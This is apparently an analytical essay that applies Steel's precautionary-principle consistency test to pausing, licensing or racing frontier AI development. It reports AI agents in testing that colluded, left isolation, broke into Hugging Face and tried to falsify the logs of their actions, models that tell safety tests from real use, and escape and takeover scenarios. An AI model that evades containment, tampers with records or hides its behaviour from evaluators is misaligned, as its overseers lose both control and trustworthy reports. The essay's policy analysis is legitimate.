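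Estimates from three areas of AI research put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9, though they rest on little data. If *r* stayed in that range after AI took over all the research, and nothing else slowed progress, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. But computing power could be a bottleneck, because software improvements alone probably can't cause an explosion if researchers need ever larger experiments to find them. So the evidence for an intelligence explosion is mechanism only, though researchers have tried to measure part of the mechanism. An explosion would give people less time to notice the following dangers and respond, though it isn't a harm in itself.

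**Loss of control.** In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of roughly 1,200 AI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models), and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

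Loss of control is therefore already an observed harm at the serious level, but nobody has seen AI systems that people couldn't stop. Chan and colleagues think that more capable systems might spread beyond their operators' computers and form networks that are hard to contain, and that the worst result could be extinction. The July attack supports some steps in that scenario, since the agents cooperated and left their test environment. But OpenAI could still shut them down, so permanent loss of control is still supported by a mechanism only, although the evidence is clearly better than it was before July. Someone who thinks the attack resembles the extreme case closely enough could call it a precedent, which would affect the verdict on a pause.

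**Biological misuse.** *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of AI's dangers, with contributions from over 100 experts. In the survey, 23 per cent of the best-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse, according to a briefing of the same title by Fattahi (2026). In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

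AI that could be misused to make biological weapons doesn't necessarily make an attack more likely. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a lawyers' summary of that report, describes substantial uncertainty about how much AI adds to the danger, because such weapons are difficult to make in practice. People have carried out small biological attacks without AI, including the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Serious harm therefore has a precedent, but the case for an AI-assisted attack that kills millions rests only on a mechanism by which it could happen. Better AI would also help defenders, but perhaps less than attackers. Chan and colleagues point out that a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to make a vaccine and give it to each person.

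**Cyberattacks.** Criminals and groups linked to governments already use AI in attacks, and Fattahi notes that AI agents have reached the top 5 per cent in hacking competitions. Serious harm has therefore been observed. The case for an attack that kills a million people, perhaps by shutting down power and water across a large country for months, rests only on a proposed mechanism. Defenders have a better chance of keeping up here because their work is also mostly digital.

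**Concentration of power.** Rivals, courts, voters and their own staff hold governments and companies in check. Chan and colleagues argue that these checks work only while nobody can vastly outperform everyone else. A state with a modest military lead might use an intelligence explosion to make that lead decisive, and rivals who feared this might attack first. Inside a country, a leader who automated the work of officials would need the cooperation of fewer people to seize power.

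New technology has often helped governments to conquer or repress, so serious harm of this kind has a precedent. A dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow has a possible mechanism but no precedent. It counts as a permanent catastrophe even though some humans would still be in charge, because nearly everyone else would have lost control for good. The spread of AI to many countries and companies could prevent it.

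### Does a forgone benefit count as a harm?

The largest harm of slowing AI is that people would get its benefits later or never. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to popularise the idea that AI could cause human extinction, but he advocates moving fast. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day and that AI far more capable than humans might cure disease and ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

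In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without such AI, and 1,400 years with it if the launch goes well. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so when *x* is below about 97 per cent. If a successful launch gave people only 60 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Bostrom then adds the option of waiting for safety research. In his model, about one person in forty dies during each year of waiting. If the chance of disaster is 20 per cent at first and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, his formula gives a best delay of about eight months. If the chance starts at 50 per cent, the best delay is a little over nine years, and if it starts at 5 per cent, the best choice is to launch at once. Some of his other models give different dates, but in most of them the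 best delay is no more than a few years.

The estimated harm of delay is large even without assuming a 1,400-year lifespan. About 62 million people die each year, or 170,000 a day. If advanced AI would reduce annual deaths by 1.6 per cent, delaying it by a year would lead to about a million more deaths.

There are two good reasons to leave these deaths off the list. First, Steel says the precautionary principle is mainly for decisions in which a short-term gain, "often for an influential party", competes with a harm that is uncertain or far away. Faster AI development looks like such a gain for AI companies. Second, forgone benefits are everywhere, so counting them all would bring back the problem of opportunity costs, and nearly any spending would fail the test. The problem would arise even for a government that did nothing to AI, since it could have saved lives by funding AI research more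 generously.

But a patient who dies for lack of a treatment has lost more than a short-term gain, and she isn't an influential party. Steel's answer to the appeal to negative duties also makes it hard to ignore her, because a government that forbids a company to train a model that would have led to a cure has acted, not merely failed to help.

Suppose a harbourmaster stops a volunteer lifeboat from launching because the sea is too rough. The people on the sinking ship would also have drowned if the town had no lifeboat, but it has one, and he blocked their rescue. He may have been right, since the crew might have drowned too, but he still had to count the deaths of the people on the ship. A town council that once spent money on a park instead of a second lifeboat is in a different position, because it didn't stop anyone from launching.

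I think the best answer from these cases is that a forgone benefit counts when the precaution blocks something that would otherwise have happened and people who go without it suffer a harm that meets the harm condition. The evidence for the whole chain also has to meet the knowledge condition. Under this rule, slow drug approval still counts, but most opportunity costs don't. The rule also fits Steel's advice to define harm as missing a safety target. Someone who dies of cancer at fifty falls short of any sensible health target, whatever the reason, while someone who misses out on a higher income or a thousand extra years of life usually doesn't fall short of one.

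Each answer has consequences for AI:

- If forgone benefits never count, delayed medicine drops off the list, and so does AI's possible help against other disasters. A less careful rival, a sudden jump after a pause and a war over enforcement all stay on it, so the list is still long.
- If every forgone benefit counts, almost any delay to a promising technology fails under a harm condition of mass death. That includes the safety trials that every new medicine goes through.
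- If only blocked benefits count, delayed medicine stays on the list as a possible cause of mass death. It triggers a version of the principle that covers mass death and accepts a plausible mechanism, but not one that covers only permanent catastrophes.

Bostrom might dispute the last point. He remarks that if nobody builds such AI, everyone alive will die anyway. Someone who cares only about people now living might therefore think that deaths from old age are nearly as bad as extinction, since extinction mainly brings those deaths forward. Most people would disagree, because ordinary deaths leave children and grandchildren behind. Bostrom sets future generations aside, and in the online forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he stresses that an overall judgement would have to include factors he left out. His remark also applies much better to a permanent ban than to a delay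 of a few years.

Bostrom says that older people should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less time to wait. Häggström, who gives his age as 58 in *Full speed ahead*, does not accept this argument. He worries about being killed by AI before he reaches 65, and he calls arguments for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Whether someone prefers an early launch depends on how likely they think it is to kill them, as well as on their age.

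The evidence that AI would bring large medical gains is also weaker than the number of deaths suggests. Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of the most advanced kind would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach patients. Chan and colleagues add that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much if experiments remain slow. Delays to medicines have harmed patients before, so harm at the serious level has a precedent. But the only evidence that slower AI would cause a million deaths is a mechanism by which it could. This matches the treatment of biological attacks, where disease can certainly kill but AI's contribution is uncertain.

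### The other dangers of slowing

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Some are effects of campaigning, such as the loss of credibility if people call for a pause, nobody listens and no disaster happens. An official deciding whether to impose a pause can leave those out. The rest mostly concern who builds advanced AI, when, and under what conditions.

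**A less careful rival.** Bostrom says that the leading AI developers are only a few months ahead of their competitors, so even a short pause by one company or country could hand the lead to another. Work could also move underground or into military programmes, where outsiders would see less of it. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) gives a reason to expect some rivals to be reckless. He finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. Better safety techniques might then simply encourage them to launch sooner.

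This has a precedent at the serious level. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, and in 1979 anthrax from one of its plants killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk. But the rival won't necessarily be less careful. Bostrom himself thinks a competitor might agree to stop too if the case for extra precautions were very clear.

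**A jump after the pause.** If companies stop training new models but chips and algorithms keep improving, someone can use all those improvements at once when the pause ends. This is often called an *overhang*. Bostrom thinks the resulting burst of progress could be riskier than steady growth, partly because society would have had no chance to adapt to weaker systems. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches human experts at research, one leading developer's present computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Several more years of chip production would make that workforce larger. Nobody has seen such a jump happen with AI, so the argument rests only on the proposed mechanism, and the size of the jump depends on whether the pause also limits chips. Continued development could also end in a sudden jump, through an intelligence explosion.

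**Less safety research on frontier systems.** Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive just after the most advanced AI exists, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. He calls this a "safety windfall". If he's right, pausing early would leave researchers studying the wrong systems. His models assume very fast progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year, without measuring these rates. Fattahi reports that models have learned to tell safety tests from real use, and Chan and colleagues say that recent generations are harder to oversee, so having the real system may help less than Bostrom expects. Researchers could also keep studying existing models during a pause in training new ones. Only a proposed mechanism supports the link between the lost research and any later disaster.

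Enforcing an international pause on AI could lead to conflict, because a pause gives countries a reason to cheat and to accuse each other of cheating. This kind of harm has a serious precedent in the invasion of Iraq, where suspected weapons violations led to a war that killed hundreds of thousands of people. Nuclear powers could go to war over a hidden data centre in a similar way, but there is no precedent for that.

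Bostrom also fears that a worldwide system of inspection and control could become totalitarian. If a permanent dictatorship counts as a permanent catastrophe when AI causes it, it also has to count as one when such a system causes it. Anyone who dismisses this danger as far-fetched should explain why the same kind of dictatorship is more plausible when it results from a lead in AI.

Advanced AI might help people prevent nuclear war or defend against engineered diseases, and a pause would postpone that help. In Binder's model, which weighs this delay against the danger of AI, waiting is worthwhile as long as safety research improves the chance of a safe launch faster than the other dangers accumulate. For example, if those dangers had a one in a thousand chance of ending humanity each year, waiting another year would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a safe launch by more than about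 0.1 per cent.

AI could easily make these other dangers worse before it reduces them. Bostrom thinks that if the world's death rate changed suddenly around the arrival of the most advanced AI, it would more likely rise than fall, through new bioweapons, drones or war. Someone who cites engineered pandemics as a reason for hurrying also has to count them among the harms of developing AI, since AI may help to cause them. Cybersecurity has a smaller version of the same problem, because rules against harmful hacking tools can also hold back defenders, as Inside Privacy notes.

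### The two lists

Here are the grades together. A dash means that nobody has described a convincing path from the harm to that level of severity.

| Harm | Serious | Mass death | Permanent catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Going ahead** | | | |
| AI systems escape control | Observed | Mechanism | Mechanism |
| Biological attack with AI's help | Precedent | Mechanism | Mechanism, disputed |
| Cyberattack with AI's help | Observed | Mechanism | – |
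| Concentration of power | Precedent | Mechanism | Mechanism |
| **Slowing** | | | |
| Delayed medicine and science | Precedent | Mechanism | – |
| Less careful rival takes the lead | Precedent | Mechanism | Mechanism |
| Sudden jump after a pause | Mechanism | Mechanism | Mechanism |
| Less safety research | Mechanism | Mechanism | Mechanism |
| Conflict or harsh enforcement | Precedent | Mechanism | Mechanism |
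| Other dangers left in place | Mechanism | Mechanism | Mechanism, disputed |

Only developing AI has caused observed harms, but that isn't much evidence that slowing is safer. Companies have been developing AI at full speed for years, and no government has yet imposed a long pause, so nobody has seen what a pause would do.

The three grades are also too coarse to show a connection between the lists. A less careful rival, a sudden jump or a lack of safety research can cause a permanent catastrophe only if advanced AI is dangerous. Each requires everything that loss of control requires, plus a further step, such as the rival being more reckless than the developer who paused. So the evidence for them can't be better than the evidence for loss of control, and it is probably a little worse. People who think the danger from AI is science fiction therefore can't use these three entries against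 a pause. They have to rely on delayed medicine, conflict, and dangers unrelated to AI.

### How published uses of the principle treat slowing

Recent applications of the precautionary principle to AI pay much less attention to the harms of slowing its development. In one, the target harm is the suffering of an AI that turns out to be conscious. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) compares two versions of the principle for this case. The original depends on how likely an AI is to be sentient, meaning conscious with good or bad experiences. The revised version depends on how likely it is to have states that would be good or bad experiences *if* it were conscious.

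The revised principle gives a clear answer when an AI has no such states, because nobody needs to protect it. But it could cover far more systems, and people could waste resources protecting AI that feels nothing. Partly for this reason, the paper concludes that the revision isn't really an improvement. The paper sensibly uses the costs of precaution to choose between versions of the principle, but this differs from Steel's test. Under that test, what would matter is whether protecting AI systems could itself cause a harm as bad as the suffering it prevents, and wasted money usually isn't that bad.

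The other application is much closer to a pause. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law article, argues that governments have a duty under international law to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. It holds that alarm among leading experts is enough to meet the Rio threshold of "threats of serious or irreversible damage", even though scientists disagree about whether the threat exists. The article also favours putting the burden of proof on developers, so that companies wouldn't get permission to sell AI products until people fully understand the possible harms, including extinction. It concedes that this reversal of the burden lacks sufficient international support, and cites a 2010 judgment in which the International Court of Justice declined to read a precautionary approach that way.

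The article presents the harms of slowing AI mostly as an objection from critics. The legal scholar John McGinnis contrasts the "certainty of substantial benefits" from AI with the lack of consensus about extinction, and Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin warn that precaution will hold back growth and social progress. The article replies that the Rio wording requires governments to choose cost-effective measures, meaning the cheapest way to reach a goal, but doesn't require a measure's benefits to exceed its costs. It adds that Sunstein himself accepts an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks when nobody can assign probabilities.

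This is a good reply to the objection that regulation is expensive, but it doesn't answer the objection that regulation could also end in catastrophe, because the Anti-Catastrophe Principle would then apply to the regulation too. The article comes close to this problem when it describes an arms race in which nobody can safely stop alone, and it proposes shared international rules as the solution. But it doesn't discuss whether enforcing those rules could lead to war, or whether a country outside them could take the lead.

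Its legal argument makes the omission harder to defend. The article bases the duty to regulate on the right to life and acknowledges that AI may also protect that right, for example by helping to control disease outbreaks. If the right to life obliges a government to act on uncertain threats to large numbers of people, patients who might die because a treatment came late have a claim under the same right.

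## Does a pause in AI development pass the test?

A pause of a few days or weeks by one company can meet Steel's consistency requirement, while a long halt by one country or by the whole world usually fails it. These verdicts, like the grades for each harm, are an application of his test and not his own. They use two versions of the precautionary principle:

- **Extinction version.** If there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which an activity could cause a permanent catastrophe, stop it or significantly restrict it.
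- **Precedent version.** If an activity, or something similar to it, has already caused serious harm, stop it or significantly restrict it.

Both versions apply to the development of the most advanced AI, because permanent loss of control has a plausible mechanism and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a serious harm. Each version therefore recommends some restriction on AI development, and the restriction passes the test if that version does not also recommend against it.

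### Four kinds of pause

**One company stops alone.** In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described an industry consensus that no lab could risk slowing down alone. Two labs briefly did so before the end of the year.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on 1 October.

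Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, because it wanted better security and alignment first. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data.) The company said no incident had prompted the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continued and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

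**One country imposes a moratorium.** In September 2026 American lawmakers, including Senator Bernie Sanders, proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The bill would also create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It has little chance of becoming law soon. President Trump opposes binding rules on AI, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). Democrats will have 56 and at least 250 after winning the November elections. Steel's test concerns the harms a measure might do, regardless of its chances in Congress.

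A pause could take the form of a verified international halt agreed to by governments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty for this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The treaty would limit how much computation a developer may use to train a model, track AI chips to check compliance, and ban research that leads toward superintelligence. People could keep using existing safe AI. The institute admits that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet.

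In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed using hardware to pause AI development for roughly ten years. Chip makers would stop producing chips that can train new models and would instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models efficiently but are of no practical use for training. Two of the researchers, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explain the plan in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus.

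"Pacing the Frontier", a letter that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026, is more cautious. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Fortune (2026) quotes its claim that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause. A verified halt would need the tools it asks for, but the letter leaves open whether to use them.

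**A threshold triggers the pause.** Companies keep training until a model reaches a level of capability for which they lack the required safeguards, and then must stop until they have those safeguards. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed such a law, under which an agency would set the thresholds and could block the training or release of models that fell short. On the same day OpenAI proposed requiring developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports.

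Amodei (2026) wouldn't call his proposal a pause, since *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". But a company without the required safeguards would still have to stop training.

### The verdicts

Some of the grades for slowing AI in general don't apply to a particular pause, because a short pause can't do everything a long one can. The table assumes that the country's moratorium lasts several years and covers all training of more capable models. It also assumes that the threshold pause applies in one country and stops training for a few months at a time. Each cell gives the version under which the harm blocks the pause.

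| Countervailing harm | One company, six weeks | One country, several years | Verified world halt, ten years | Threshold pause, one country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival takes the lead | Extinction, if a reckless rival is close | Both | Extinction | Extinction, once the stops use up the lead |
| Delayed medicine | – | Precedent | Precedent | Precedent |
| Sudden jump afterwards | – | Extinction | Extinction | – |
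| Less safety research | – | Extinction | Extinction | – |
| Conflict or harsh enforcement | – | – | Both | – |
| Other dangers left in place | – | Extinction, disputed | Extinction, disputed | – |
| **Extinction version** | **Pass, unless a reckless rival is close** | **Fail** | **Fail** | **Pass at first** |
| **Precedent version** | **Pass** | **Fail** | **Fail** | **Fail, unless medical tools are exempt** |

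The first row depends on the size of the lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, Anthropic's six-week delay could let another American company overtake it, but not a Chinese one. So the delay passes the extinction version unless the American company that benefits is less careful than Anthropic. OpenAI's 11-day delay seems too short for anyone to overtake it.

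An official applying the extinction version can ignore very small contributions on both sides, including the little that a small loss of lead adds to the danger. Small contributions to climate change did count against closing nuclear plants, but the catastrophe version has to count them, because otherwise it would give no country a reason to restrict its own coal. The extinction version applies to a single company's training run without counting them, because one run could produce the model that escapes.

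One company's pause does little to delay medical advances, since other companies' models remain available and keep improving. For the same reason, it protects people only from that company's own mistakes.

A US moratorium of several years would outlast the lead that Amodei describes. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead is larger than Amodei allows, partly because he doubts that China would push the frontier much further after catching up. This is a reasonable point, since copying a leader is easier than leading, and it makes the harm less likely. But the extinction version requires only a plausible mechanism, and there still is one. The precedent version also blocks the moratorium, because the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after other countries had given theirs up.

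A verified halt deals fairly well with the precedent of the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors. Chip tracking and inspections would make cheating much harder. A hidden project is still plausible, though, so the possibility of a rival taking the lead still rules out the halt under the extinction version. Enforcement also adds a risk of war that the other designs don't have. The invasion of Iraq is a precedent for serious harm of this kind, and a war between nuclear powers could cause a permanent catastrophe.

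The threshold pause does best among the designs that cover more than one company. The rule binds every American developer, so none gains on the others and only foreign rivals can take the lead. Researchers can keep studying the latest models during each stop, and a few months is too short for a large stock of unused chips to build up. But two five-month stops would together use up most or all of the lead that Amodei describes, and the extinction version would then block the next stop.

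### Are the other dangers as well supported as loss of control?

Most long pauses fail the extinction version almost automatically, because a plausible mechanism is such a low standard of evidence. A defender of pausing can raise the standard a little by requiring that people have already observed some steps of the mechanism. Loss of control still meets this standard, because the July attack included some of those steps. The pause then passes if the harms that blocked it don't meet the new standard.

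Three of them (a reckless rival, a sudden jump and a lack of safety research) probably don't, because each requires a further step beyond loss of control that nobody has observed in AI development.

A *hostile* rival is different. Amodei worries that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Such a state could impose permanent rule with AI that did exactly what it was told, so this danger doesn't depend on anyone losing control of AI. There is also precedent for some of the steps, since states have often used a technological lead to conquer others. The evidence for this danger seems about as good as the evidence for loss of control, and that parity is enough to block one country's moratorium even under the higher standard.

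The risk from a hostile rival matters much less if the rival pauses too. thezvi takes Amodei to be objecting to a pause while China continues, and wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause by all relevant parties. Amodei's other two reasons, that AI has great benefits and that people can build it safely, would still apply. But the benefits don't rule out a pause under the extinction version, because delayed medicine isn't a permanent catastrophe.

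The crucial harm from a world halt is a war over enforcement. Countries have gone to war over suspected weapons, and several have nuclear weapons, so some of the steps toward this harm have also been observed. But Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and neither strike set off a wider war. Even a large nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. The evidence that enforcement could kill millions is therefore arguably stronger than the evidence that escaped AI could, but the evidence that enforcement could end humanity is arguably weaker. A halt may therefore do better on the test if the harm condition is extinction rather than mass death.

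The other possible objections to a halt come from extinction risks unrelated to AI, which a halt would leave in place for longer. An objection based on them would need evidence that advanced AI would reduce those risks rather than add to them, and that evidence is thinner than the evidence for loss of control.

The best case for a worldwide halt is that the evidence about AI comes from the systems themselves, and some of the people who build them find it alarming. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one in July could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The evidence about enforcement is less direct, since it comes from other weapons and treaties. A verified halt would also remove most of the danger from hostile or reckless rivals.

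The best argument that a pause fails the test is that a halt could go wrong in many ways. A hidden project could succeed, enforcement could lead to war, the inspectors' powers could grow into a dictatorship, or the halt could collapse after a change of government and end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities. The knowledge condition applies to the claim that a halt could cause *some* permanent catastrophe, so the evidence for all these routes counts together. Critics can add that OpenAI was able to shut its agents down, and that no one has observed an attack like July's leading to permanent loss of control, just as no one has observed an invasion like that of Iraq leading to a war that ends civilisation.

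The case against a pause seems stronger than the case for it when only one country stops, because a hostile rival is a direct objection. For a worldwide halt, the two cases are close. If an official judges the evidence on each side to be equally strong, both the halt and continued development trigger the extinction version of the precautionary principle, as both options did in the cracked dam example. She then needs another rule to choose between them, such as comparing how likely each is to end in catastrophe.

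### Racing ahead as a precaution

Some people think faster AI development is safer, because slow progress leaves patients to die or lets a hostile state get ahead. Amodei has accepted part of this argument, according to Semafor, which reports that he argued in an earlier essay that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. If the aim of racing ahead regardless of the danger is to prevent a harm, it is a precaution in Steel's sense and has to pass the same test.

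Racing to develop AI fails under both versions. The extinction version recommends against racing because it could lead to permanent loss of control by a plausible mechanism. The attack on Hugging Face is enough for the precedent version to recommend against it too.

A different choice of version doesn't help if the version uses only evidence and severity. Here are the two target harms of racing next to one of its countervailing harms:

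| Severity | Target: delayed medicine | Target: rival takes the lead | Countervailing: AI escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | Precedent | Precedent | Observed |
| Mass death | Mechanism | Mechanism | Mechanism |
| Permanent catastrophe | – | Mechanism | Mechanism |

At every level, the evidence that AI could escape control is at least as good as the evidence for either target harm. So any such version of the precautionary principle that applies to slowing AI also recommends against racing.

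A version of the precautionary principle that covers only serious harms already caused by AI development or by a pause would support even a ten-year halt. Nobody has observed any harm from a long pause, but that is because nobody has tried one. If governments had halted AI development in 2015 and kept it halted, a proposal to restart it could have passed under the same version.

There are better reasons to think that racing fares worse. Anyone who fears that a reckless rival's AI will escape has much the same reason to fear that their own AI will escape, and racing probably makes both escapes more likely because rivals speed up in response.

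The fear of a hostile rival is the best case for racing. Defenders of racing could say that the evidence about escape concerns careless developers, and that their own side would take more care. But the agents in July belonged to a leading American company, and Amodei says milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He believes people can build AI safely, but he still calls building it too fast "reckless".

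Racing to cure disease faces a different problem. Only a mechanism supports the claim that *slower AI* would cause a million deaths. This doesn't refute Bostrom's argument for speed, which compares probabilities and years of life rather than relying on the precautionary principle.

An official could still make racing to develop AI pass the test by choosing a version of the precautionary principle that covers only one kind of harm, such as domination by a foreign power, and so excludes loss of control to AI. Counting only accidents helped the case for the nuclear closures in the same way. Here too, she would need a reason for the distinction that she would accept if it counted against her.

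The fact that racing to develop AI fails the test doesn't justify a pause, since the same version of the precautionary principle can recommend against both. A defender of a pause has to look for a design whose harms wouldn't lead that version to recommend against it.

### Changing the design

A shorter pause can remove two of the blocking harms, a rival's lead and the sudden jump. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and he thinks using the time for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. But he estimates that the United States is rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, so it can't slow down that much on its own without losing its lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants to restrict exports of advanced chips to China and protect American models from theft.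 These measures could lengthen the US lead, but they might also make China less willing to join a shared halt.

A short pause leaves little time for research. OpenAI's 11-day pause gave it time to find and repair holes in its security, but not to find out why its agents tried to get through them.

How a pause ends affects what happens afterwards. If it ends on a fixed date, every developer can prepare to train the largest possible model as soon as it lifts. Governments could reduce the jump by raising the limit in stages as safety improves, which is roughly how OpenAI's proposal for limits on superintelligence works. But somebody would have to judge when each stage is safe. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. OpenAI's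 exit from its own pause was also hard to check. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found flaws in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review and hadn't verified the company's repairs.

Thresholds need a good measure too. OpenAI favours perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that companies calculate perplexity differently. A poor measure could let a dangerous model stay below the threshold or cause a harmless one to trigger a stop.

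Verification can prevent hidden projects, but it makes harsh enforcement harder to avoid. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that controlling computing power isn't enough, because AI would still improve through better data and algorithms. If a treaty allows research on these, the improvements accumulate during the halt and make the jump in AI capabilities afterwards larger. If it bans the research, inspectors have to find out what scientists are working on, which requires much more intrusive powers than counting chips.

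Inference-only chips reduce this conflict but don't end it. A few companies dominate the supply chain for advanced chips, so governments could do much of the enforcement at a small number of factories. The stock of chips that can train models would also stop growing, making the jump smaller. Governments would still have to deal with existing training chips, and research on algorithms could continue.

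A treaty could also rule out military force and punish violations only by cutting off the supply of chips. The invasion of Iraq would then no longer be a close precedent. But such a treaty would protect less well, because a country that could make its own chips might ignore it with little penalty.

Under the precedent version, medical exemptions address the harm that blocks the threshold pause. Both plans for a world halt already let people keep using existing models. Governments could also exempt narrow medical tools, such as models that predict protein shapes, so that the halt would delay only treatments that need a more capable general model. Nobody has seen such a delay harm patients, and the cases of slow drug approval aren't similar enough to be a precedent because they involved drugs that already existed. A ban on superintelligence alone, like the one in the Sanders bill, wouldn't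 cover narrow tools.

The exemption also carries a risk, because some of the best biological tools could help someone design a weapon. It would have to exclude general models, since a company could train one "for medicine" and then use it for anything. A worldwide halt with this exemption, inspections and no military enforcement would probably pass the precedent version. Under the extinction version, a successful hidden project would still be a plausible route to a permanent catastrophe, so the halt would pass only if the official required stronger evidence than plausibility.

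## Does licensing of AI developers pass the test?

Licensing can pass Steel's requirement where a long pause fails, because companies that can show their systems are safe can keep developing them. A pause stops every developer, careful or not, until the government lets them start again. Under licensing, each company has to persuade an official before it trains or releases a model, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the Wingspread participants wanted. One company might wait two months, and another might never get permission. Since training never stops everywhere at once, there is much less danger of a sudden jump than after a pause.

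The difference between licensing and a pause shrinks as the standard of proof rises. In 2025, several developers couldn't rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons. A regulator that required them to rule this out would have had to deny all of them licenses, and licensing would have become an indefinite pause.

### The Sanders–Casar charter

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would also license advanced AI that falls short of superintelligence. Any company that builds or sells such systems would need a charter from the new Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The rule would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more arithmetic operations. Outside researchers think OpenAI used about twice that for GPT-4,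 released in 2023, so the rule would reach well beyond the newest models. The department's secretary would adjust the threshold every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

A company with a charter would still need approval for each model before deploying it. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or disable it. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) explains that companies would have to give the secretary complete access to their data centres and digital systems. People who recklessly break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

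The hardest question is what evidence a company must offer, and the sponsors leave much of it to the department's rules. Their summary does name a system's ability to change its own functions as one warning sign.

The regime would begin with a pause lasting until the department was fully staffed and had set its rules. Few agencies are ever fully staffed, and a president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty. During the pause, companies couldn't train, modify or fine-tune the systems the bill covers. Read literally, this ban would stop a company from retraining a model to remove a dangerous behaviour.

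The ban could also leave the department with little to license. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, and some people would say the best models of 2026 already can. The bill is still in committee, and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders will revive it when the new Congress meets in January.

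The idea of licensing AI is older than this bill. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain capability level. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues from the same summer, discussed licences as one way to enforce safety standards. Under another early design, AI:FAR's *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint*, the developer of a high-risk model would seek permission from a national regulator or a recognised peer review process before training it. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, proposes three tiers of licence, starting with a training licence at the same threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

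### What current law requires

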